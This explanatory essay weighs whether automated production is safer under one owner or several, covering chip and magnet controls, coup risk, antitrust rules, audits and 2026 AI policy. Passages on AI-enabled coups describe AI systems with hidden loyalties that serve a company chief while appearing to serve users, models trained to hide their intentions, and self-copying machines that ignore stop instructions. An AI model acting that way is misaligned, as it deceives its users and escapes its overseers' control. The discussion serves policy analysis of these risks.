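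Chip controls had a more mixed effect. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The government relented that summer, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow this in January 2026. By then, Chinese firms had a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

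Supply threats tend to become less effective as other countries develop their own sources. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, other countries reopened or expanded mines, and China's share of world mining fell from about 97% to about 60% within a decade. China's dominance in refining and magnets lasted much longer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to help it build a large magnet plant.

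Cutting off a producer's supplies could still limit a breakout. Suppose a producer has 10,000 robots and enough magnets in storage for 30,000 more. Without new supplies, it can double its robots twice, to 40,000, and then has to stop, however fast its factories could otherwise grow. To go further, it would have to stockpile more magnets first, and its suppliers would probably notice. This protection ends once the producer can make all its own inputs.

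### Why firms rarely threaten force

Almost everything above concerns states. A firm would have difficulty deterring a rival by threatening to wreck its factories, because the rival has to hear the threat, and a threat to commit a crime is evidence against whoever makes it. Governments could also seize the firm's plants and arrest its managers. The East India Company had an army of about a quarter of a million men in the early nineteenth century, but it held its powers under a British charter, and the British government took over its territories and army in 1858.

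Firms can threaten to stop supplying one another, but governments often control that threat too. ASML has never sold its most advanced lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers because the Dutch government has not allowed it. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's plant there. Honda had to cut car production in North America within weeks. Neither Nexperia's owner nor its customers could settle the dispute themselves, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

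Connected machines give firms a new form of leverage. In 2022 Russian troops took almost $5 million worth of John Deere farm equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, and CNN reported that someone had locked the machines remotely by the time they reached Chechnya. A robot maker or AI supplier could do the same to a customer that had become a rival. After one such lockout, other customers would probably insist on running the software themselves, so the tactic would be unlikely to work again.

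## Is a single owner safer than several?

Races, breakouts and first strikes require at least two producers, so they could not happen if a single owner controlled all of the world's automated production. But no one would be able to stop that owner. No such owner has ever existed, so the debate relies on arguments, historical comparisons and guesses at probabilities.

### What one owner would make easier

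80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce some of the dangers of AI. A sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people could misuse a dangerous technology if only one organisation had it. Both points apply to factories too. In the race model described earlier, a team with no rivals would take full precautions, because it would be certain to win.

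A sole owner could also take its time over decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the value of time with the Cuban missile crisis. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If events had moved ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Rivals with fast-growing factories might have to make decisions at that pace.

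A single owner would also make safeguards simpler. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a way to prevent people from making weapons with molecular manufacturing without regulating it so heavily that the technology was wasted. People everywhere could have nanofactories, self-contained machines that would keep all their molecular equipment inside, while a central authority controlled what they made. Restricted design software would let anyone invent products but limit what the products could do. For example, a designer might be free to arrange approved building blocks but unable to change the chemistry inside them.

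Under this plan, a billion households could own nanofactories, which would put the HHI for ownership close to zero, but one authority would control them all, so the HHI for control would be 1. The authority could improve a safeguard once and send it to every machine, but a flaw would also reach every machine. If one household in a million broke the lock, there would be a thousand unlocked nanofactories, each of which might be able to make more. The plan therefore works only if nanofactories can't make unlocked copies and nobody else builds a different kind.

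Nick Bostrom calls the most complete form of central control a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races, but he also warns that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

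A singleton doesn't have to own any factories. A world government that could inspect and close any private plant would be a singleton, and it could prevent a race while leaving ownership multipolar. An owner might also become a singleton without planning to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government.

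Moving from several owners to one could be more dangerous than either arrangement. 80,000 Hours points out that the prospect of one winner raises the stakes, so powerful people may take bigger risks to avoid losing. A plan to create one safe owner could therefore start a race for control, even if it was meant to prevent one.

### One reckless owner, or one careful one

Having more owners also raises the chance that one of them is reckless. A reader made this argument in the comments on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. Each additional project is another draw, even if nobody is racing. The reader argued that a good draw doesn't make up for a bad one, because destroying is easier than defending, so the safest policy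 is to draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully.

Davidson replied that one good project might save the rest. A single responsible developer could find a reliable way to make AI do what people want and share it, or produce convincing evidence that standard methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved the problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The arithmetic behind the urn works in his favour here. If each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one finds it is

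1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The reader doubted that companies would hand such a valuable discovery to their competitors and had seen no sign of a race to be the safest. Davidson thought that the careful project matters more for now, but that the reckless one could matter more once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

Whether a single factory owner is safer than several depends on what the owners might discover or release. A better emergency stop for robots would spread easily, because customers and insurers would demand it. But one careless owner would be enough to release a machine that copies itself and ignores instructions to stop, and other owners' safe machines might not be able to contain it.

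### Machines that don't refuse orders

The main argument against a single owner is that it could seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had launched a coup wanted to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to attack. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of obstacle to a coup, even in established democracies.

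In the simplest case, a leader openly replaces people with machines that obey only that leader. An army might also buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without being told which comes first. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, some robots might follow it.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for somebody else, such as the chief executive of the company that built it. Each generation of AI could build the same loyalty into the next, until the loyalty reached systems that governments and armies rely on. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, though Davidson and colleagues consider the existing examples basic and easy to discover.

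Finally, a few people could have AI that nobody else can use. They could apply it to weapons design, hacking or political strategy, and hide how capable it was. They might not need to control a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

Davidson and colleagues think the risk is serious even with several AI companies, but significantly higher with one. If one project is far ahead, no outsider has the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a single compromised system could affect both. They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that governments avoid a single central project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

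A sole owner of automated factories would have a more direct route, because it could make weapons without first persuading an army to install its software. It might not need weapons if it could outgrow the rest of the economy, which Davidson and colleagues note could be entirely legal. If a company with 1% of national output grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than half of the total after about twelve years.

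Two things make a seizure less likely than this may suggest. Politicians, generals and other executives would lose their own power, so they have strong reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours adds that anyone planning a coup may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. If a leader took that risk, the attempt could end in a takeover by the AI, which would endanger everyone else too. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that somebody who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it.

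A successful seizure of power would also be hard to reverse, because AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. If one regime controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign power to overthrow it.

### Mistakes and theft

Even an owner with no interest in politics makes mistakes. If there are several producers, a rival's engineers can take a new robot apart, find a fault and tell customers about it. A sole owner's mistakes might be discovered only after an accident, and its own staff would be the main people able to recognise them. As automation replaced the staff, fewer people would be left to notice or complain.

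A sole owner is also a single target for theft. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of breaking into each of five producers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. A sole owner with better guards might cut this to 30%. But if it had all the best designs, it would attract far more determined thieves, and a successful theft would expose all of them.

### One Western AI project or several?

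Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) directly compares one owner with several, although it is about AI, not factories. Davidson and Hadshar consider how racing, security and power would change if the US government merged all American AGI projects or closed all but the leading one.

A single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and a government could instead regulate several projects. Rival projects also have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, and to publish safety research so that they look responsible.

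Merging American projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the chips in one project would speed up American development and might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and the American project might become bureaucratic and less inventive. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be politically harder to stop.

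Merging projects could also either strengthen or weaken security. A merged project would have more money and closer government protection, but it would provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Davidson and Hadshar think one project might do more to keep AI away from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences.

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor, less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and closer ties to the government, since there is only one president for it to work with. Officials could require it to share its technology and accept outside oversight, but its leaders might later abandon that policy. Rival companies have a more lasting reason to share their products, because they need customers.

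Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether merging the projects would be good or bad, but its best guess is that merging would probably be bad overall because of the risk from concentrated power. The paper puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of its authors' colleagues do. Somebody who put it at 50% could accept nearly all of the paper's reasoning and still prefer one project, if that project would be more careful. Forethought also expects that how well either arrangement is run will matter more than which one is chosen.

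### What changes when the asset is factories

A thief can copy an AI model in hours, but someone who steals the design of an automated factory still has to build the factory. This weakens the security argument for a single owner, at least until machines can build factories quickly. An enemy that can't steal a factory may still try to destroy it, and one owner's plants may share a weak point.

Pooling factories also brings less benefit than pooling chips. Developers can combine their chips to train one better model, while two groups of factories produce about the same whether they have one owner or two. Davidson's growth model is an exception because larger producers grow faster in it. If two producers with capacities of 50 merge, they reach 1,000 by the time they would have reached a combined total of only about 180 as separate firms, assuming neither could learn from the other. But the model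 uses the fastest growth Davidson and Hadshar consider plausible, and sharing designs would have a similar effect to merging.

Merging every producer would be a much larger task than merging AI projects, because the United States has only a handful of leading AI developers but more than 200,000 manufacturing firms. A government that wanted one point of control would find it easier to take over a chokepoint, such as the AI that runs the plants or the supply of robot joints. This would bring many of the dangers of a single owner even if no one formally owned all the producers, as in Phoenix and Treder's plan.

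The urn argument applies mainly to disasters that one owner's decision could spread everywhere, such as releasing a design for machines that copy themselves. An accident in an ordinary factory usually stays local, and the number of such accidents depends on the number of factories, not the number of owners.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented, and it only shows how the arguments trade off. Suppose each owner has an independent 2% chance of causing a worldwide disaster over some period. With N owners, the chance of at least one disaster is

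1 − 0.98^N

which is 2% for one owner and about 9.6% for five. If this were the only danger, one owner would always be safest.

Now add a chance s that a sole owner seizes power, and assume that the chance falls to s/N when there are N owners, because the others can expose or resist an attempt. If the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.98^N × (1 − s/N)

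| Owners | Disaster only | Disaster or seizure, s = 2% | Disaster or seizure, s = 10% | Disaster or seizure, s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 18.5% | 19.1% | 20.7% |

When s is 2%, one owner is still the safest. When it is 10%, two owners are safest and five are slightly safer than one. When it is 30%, the best number is four, at 14.7%. If both dangers are small and p is each owner's chance of disaster, the total is roughly pN + s/N, which is lowest when

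N ≈ √(s/p)

By the same approximation, N owners are safer than one when s is more than about N times p. For five owners, this threshold is 10%, and the exact value is 9.5%. The next table shows how the threshold changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Five owners are safer than one if s is above |
|---|---|
| As in the first table | 9.5% |
| The chance of seizure falls with the square of the number of owners | 8% |
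| Half of each owner's disaster risk comes from a cause that would hit all of them together | 4.9% |
| All of the disaster risk comes from such a cause | 0 |
| Competition doubles each owner's disaster risk when there are five | 20% |
| A seizure is only half as bad as a disaster | 19% |
| The disaster risk depends on the number of factories, and five owners have a fifth of them each | 0 |
| The chance of seizure doesn't fall with the number of owners | One owner is always safer |

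Correlated failures strengthen the case for several owners. If five owners all run the same faulty software, they will probably fail together, so the fifth adds little danger. But shared software could also make a seizure of power more likely. If one supplier's AI ran all five owners' factories and was secretly loyal to the supplier's chief executive, having several owners would offer no protection. If the risk of disaster were also fully shared, five owners would be just as dangerous as one.

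Nobody has a reliable estimate of s or p, and the threshold depends heavily on guesses about how competition affects care. Someone who expects soldiers and civil servants to remain necessary will put s near zero and prefer few owners, while someone persuaded by *AI-Enabled Coups* might put s well above 10% and prefer several. Even then, the first table gives little reason to prefer ten owners to three or four.

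### Does the number matter if nobody needs workers?

Some researchers think the number of owners is less important than whether production still needs people. Governments have less to gain from looking after citizens whose work they don't need. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same applies to economies and cultures, and that people could lose their influence gradually, without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, automated firms might use their wealth to win looser regulation, and a government that got most of its taxes from them might be reluctant to refuse.

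Countries that depend on oil are the nearest existing example, because their governments can raise revenue without taxing many workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. The evidence is mixed, and the comparison is limited because even an oil state needs people for most other work.

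People might still keep their influence by owning the machines, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that this would last. The Industrial Revolution required a great deal of capital, and landowning aristocrats held most of the wealth when it began, yet within a century or two they had become a minor force. Factories and railways grew faster than land, many were new businesses that outsiders could not easily invest in, and their managers knew far more about them than investors did. Millidge expects human owners to lose influence in a similar way if AI systems can trade and keep some of what they earn.

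Suppose the world's capital doubles repeatedly, and each time newcomers take part of the return on the old owners' holdings. If newcomers take 10% of that return, the old owners still have about 60% of all capital after ten doublings. If newcomers take half, the old owners have less than 6%. But total capital has grown about a thousandfold by then, so even in the second case the old owners are about 58 times richer than they were. Millidge accepts that people could live extremely well while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, but he worries that they would no longer have much say in what happened.

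One reply is that the newcomers would also be people, as the industrialists who displaced landowners were, unless the law or careless owners allowed AI systems to own property. Millidge agrees that the danger comes from independent AI systems. He sees little direct commercial reason to build them, but thinks they could emerge as firms gradually gave their software more autonomy. He also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, which would give governments time to tax the machines and share the proceeds.

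Another reply is that AI that faithfully served its owners would warn them if they were losing control. This answers part of the argument, but owners might ignore the warning, as the boards do in Critch's production web. The warning would also not help people who own nothing.

The number of owners affects how much bargaining power a government has. If one producer pays 60% of a country's taxes, it can threaten to leave, and the government may have to give in. If five producers pay 12% each, the government can afford to lose one, as long as they don't act together.

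The number of people who own each producer also matters. A single producer owned equally by every citizen would spread income much more widely than fifty producers owned by fifty families. Norway's oil fund, which the central bank manages under rules set by parliament, shows that one very large owner can invest on behalf of a whole population. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. A country that handed all its automated factories to one public fund would have to keep the fund's managers accountable without that dependence.

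## Which rules could keep several owners in place without a race?

If a handful of independent producers is safer than one or dozens, governments have to stop the number from falling without letting the remaining producers race. Rules that help with one goal often hurt the other. Forcing a leader to share its methods keeps rivals in business, but some may be careless. Letting producers agree to slow down makes a race less likely, but it may also let them raise prices together.

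### Blocking mergers

Merger control is the most established way to keep firms separate. Under the Clayton Act, a merger in the United States is illegal if its effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Under the guidelines that the US antitrust agencies published in 2023, a merger is presumptively illegal if it leaves the HHI above 0.18 and raises it by more than 0.01. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

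(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

If AgiBot and Unitree had merged in the third quarter of 2026, when they had 28.8% and 26.1% of humanoid shipments, the HHI would have risen by 0.15, from about 0.20 to 0.35. A merger of UBTech (19.8%) and Galbot (5.0%) would have added almost 0.02, about twice the American limit. A merger of Booster Robotics and Galbot would have added only 0.005.

The main weakness of merger control is that a producer can grow without buying anyone. Suppose five producers have 20% each, and one doubles its capacity every year while the others take two years. After four years the fast one has half of the total, without any merger for a regulator to review. American law allows a monopoly that a firm gains by growing, unless the firm has also shut rivals out unfairly. Courts can break up a firm that has shut rivals out this way, but they are slow. The government sued the telephone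 company AT&T in November 1974, and the company split up in January 1984. A producer that doubled yearly would grow about 500-fold in that time.

Merger control can also miss acquisitions across layers. If an investor that makes no robots buys a robot maker, every market share stays the same. For example, the European Commission cleared SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics division, and only China's security review stopped it.

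### Making a leader share

Compulsory licensing leaves the leader intact but lets others use its inventions. In the best-studied case, Bell, the AT&T group that ran most American telephones, settled an antitrust suit in January 1956. Bell kept its monopoly and its equipment maker, Western Electric, but agreed to let American companies use almost 8,000 existing patents for free and to stay out of most other businesses.

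Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's and compared this with citations of similar patents, from the same year and technical field, that the settlement did not affect. Over the first five years, Bell's patents gained about 17% more citations than the comparison group, mostly from young and small companies. There was no effect in telephone equipment. Bell still bought nearly all its equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a better telephone switch had very few potential buyers.

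The same could happen with robots. Free use of a leader's joint designs would do little for a newcomer if the leader made its own robots and owned most of the factories that used them. Patents also describe only part of how a factory works. Much of the rest is in software, production data and engineers' heads, so a court would have to order the leader to hand over files and train its rivals.

Goldstein and Salib think antimonopoly rules for AI developers could backfire. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that firms may need some prospect of market power to invest in new products. Price controls could therefore leave customers with higher prices and worse products in the long run, and Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. The same reasoning applies to compulsory licensing if firms expect it, but less to the Bell settlement, which mostly opened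 up research that Bell had already paid for.

Who receives the technology matters more for safety. At the invented risk of 2% per owner used earlier, the chance of at least one worldwide disaster is about 6% with three owners but 64% with fifty. If the technology were a self-copying factory, a free licence to every company could lead to the fifty-owner case. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that several responsible states, but not everyone, have AI models that could help people make weapons. By the same logic, a government could license factory technology only to a few producers it had vetted, though the officials doing the vetting could favour their friends.

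### Requiring a second supplier

A large customer can create a rival to its supplier by refusing to depend on that supplier alone. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, released in 1981, it wanted another company to be able to make the chip. In 1982 Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) agreed to exchange designs for ten years, and AMD went on to make Intel's processors up to the 286. Intel then kept the design of the 386, its next processor, to itself. By that time other computer makers, such as Compaq, were buying large numbers of Intel's chips, which probably reduced IBM's influence over Intel. AMD took Intel to arbitration, designed its own version of the 386 and launched it in 1991.

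The requirement for a second supplier lasted only as long as the customer could insist on it, but by then AMD had learned enough to remain Intel's main competitor in PC processors. This is a single case, and a weaker second supplier might have failed once Intel stopped sharing its designs.

Splitting production between two suppliers raises costs, because each gains less experience. If unit cost falls 20% with every doubling of output, two suppliers that each make half of the units have unit costs 25% higher than a single supplier would. If each also learns from half of the other's output, the difference is about 10%. An army or a large carmaker might pay that much more to have a second supplier as insurance. But a producer that uses all its robots in its own factories has no customer who could demand a second supplier.

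### Agreeing to slow down

Some race models imply that producers would all be safer under a common speed limit. The trouble is that competitors who limit output together also make more money. Take the earlier example of five equal robot makers, whose robots cost $10,000 to make and sell for $11,111 when the elasticity of demand is 2. If they agree to cut output by a fifth, the price becomes

11,111 × (1/0.8)^(1/2) ≈ $12,423

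and their combined profit rises by 74%, even if the robots are no safer. If they agree instead that everyone will fit a $400 safety device, the price rises to about $11,556 and their combined profit falls by about 4%, because they sell fewer robots. An agreement that costs its members something is therefore easier to believe in, though large firms might still accept a small loss to burden smaller rivals.

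American courts make a related distinction under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement that only restricts output is usually illegal in itself, but if the restriction is part of a genuine joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts AI developers that promise to slow down together with developers that fund safety research jointly but set their own timetables. A court would be much more likely to accept the joint research.

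A safety motive may not protect an agreement between producers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures some protection, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers it only partial. Producers who agreed to limit factories would probably have a weaker case than AI developers who agreed to slow research, because building fewer robots is plainly a cut in output, while developers can dispute that slower research is one.

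In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that developers in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight gives the example of a limit under which a model that could break into computer systems on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

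Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in a proposed class action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers allege that the chief executives' public exchange on 12 September was an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions worth less.

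AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects that the largest companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

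Antitrust specialists have mostly suggested guidance instead. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most contributors opposed an exemption but thought the agencies could help by telling companies in advance whether a specific plan was legal, as they already can. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation. Regulation would avoid the cartel problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit have not agreed on it with one another, though they may have lobbied for it.

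A possible model is a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this model would also suit some AI safety work, but probably would not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Robot makers could probably rely on similar guidance to warn one another about a faulty gripper controller, but they could not rely on it to discuss how many robots to build.

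Even a legal agreement restrains only its members. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, compared the American plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If Chinese producers stayed outside an agreement to limit factories, its members would fall behind China, which already installs most of the world's new robots.

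### Auditing plants and registering fleets

Outside inspectors could check a limit without the producers having to exchange plans. A company can also admit inspectors voluntarily, as Anthropic has promised to do. There is reasonably good evidence that inspections reduce injuries in ordinary workplaces. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had inspected at random with similar ones it had not. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers detected no job losses.

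What inspectors report can depend on who chooses and pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a different system for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

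Audits can also leave production with fewer owners. A permanent inspection team that cost $2 million a year would add $20 to the cost of each robot for a company making 100,000 a year, but $400 for one making 5,000. A government could avoid this by paying the inspectors itself or by exempting small plants.

The closest international precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which subjects privately owned chemical plants to inspection once their output of certain chemicals passes a threshold. The treaty's inspectors have made thousands of visits, but they mostly see what governments declare. Syria joined in 2013 and said it had given up its chemical weapons, but investigators later held its air force responsible for sarin attacks in 2017. An undeclared robot factory would at least be harder to hide than a stock of chemicals.

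A register of large robot fleets would at least show who owns the machines, which the International Federation of Robotics' counts by country do not. If the threshold were 1,000 robots, a small workshop would not have to register, but an owner could put 900 robots into each of ten companies and register none of them, so the register would have to count all robots under common control. It would also have to list whoever supplied the AI, since the supplier might control the robots in practice. Owners would need to report often if fleets could double within weeks.

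Such a register could disappear quickly if it rested on an executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large AI training runs and computing clusters to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A consortium like Intelsat

Rivals might also avoid a race by owning the most dangerous capacity together. Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for an international AGI project. Intelsat's members paid for the system and voted in proportion to their shares.

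The United States began with 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, through a private company, Comsat. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, or 73.5% at the start. The United States could therefore block any important decision but could not make one alone.

New rules in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. They also capped any member's vote on the board at 40% and split any excess equally among the other members. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the agreement of all but three board members, regardless of how many votes they held.

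Suppose twelve robot producers adopted the 1973 rules, and one had 45% of the shares while the other eleven had 5% each. The leader would have 40% of the votes and the others about 5.5% each, so the leader would need five partners to reach two-thirds. The other eleven together would have only 60%, short of two-thirds, but any nine of them could overrule the leader under the all-but-three rule.

Intelsat lasted until its members turned it into a private company in 2001, although the Soviet Union had set up its own system in 1971 and the United States had decided in 1984 to allow private competitors. Competition would be a bigger problem for a factory consortium, because members could use what they learned to build their own plants at home. A consortium would probably work best for something that producers already share, such as a factory for robot joints. The country where the plant stood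 could still seize it, whatever the voting rules.

### Giving citizens the keys

A consortium shares control among producers, while Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving some of it to everyone. They point out that a government that pays people a share of the profits from AI can later stop paying. They argue that it would be more lasting to give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate or lease the portion, so people could withhold computing power as workers can withhold their labour.

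The same idea could extend to robots, with each person holding a key to an equal share of robot time. If a country had 300 million people and 60 million robots that ran day and night, each key would control 4.8 robot-hours a day. If a quarter of the people refused to lease their keys, a quarter of the robots would stop.

The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how the keys would work. Whoever designed the locks might be able to open them, and an owner could build machines without locks. People might also give up their keys. In the early 1990s Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up owning much of the industry. Short leases and a ban on sales would help, but a government that wanted the robots back could change both rules.

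### What binds producers in late 2026

The most prominent new commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to monitor its own models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or test method, so each company can presumably choose its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did.

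The accord concerns AI models and applies to factories only indirectly. Google has signed it, so the commitments might cover a Google model that operates FANUC's robots, if that model counts as a frontier model. FANUC, ABB, AgiBot and Tesla have not signed. Several other rules bind producers, but most cover competition, trade or the safety of individual machines.

| Rule or proposal | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it reach factories? |
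|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Six AI and chip companies | Only through the AI models that run them |
| Amodei's pacing plan | No | Developers of advanced AI | No |
| American antitrust law | Yes | Companies that affect US commerce | Yes, including agreements to build less |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes | Those who sell machines in the EU | Yes, but only the safety of the machines |
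| Chinese export licences, from 29 December 2026 | Yes | Exporters of certain robots and parts | Yes, through the supply of parts |

Of the rules in the table, the EU regulation applies most directly to the machines themselves. If a machine uses self-learning software for a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, an independent body has to assess it before sale. But no rule in the table limits how fast a producer may expand. A carmaker that bought no rivals and used safe machines could double its robot fleet every month without breaking any of them.

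New legislation could change that, although the current proposals are about AI models. The accord allows that governments might later turn its commitments into law, and Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He intends them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and others, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the start of February 2027.
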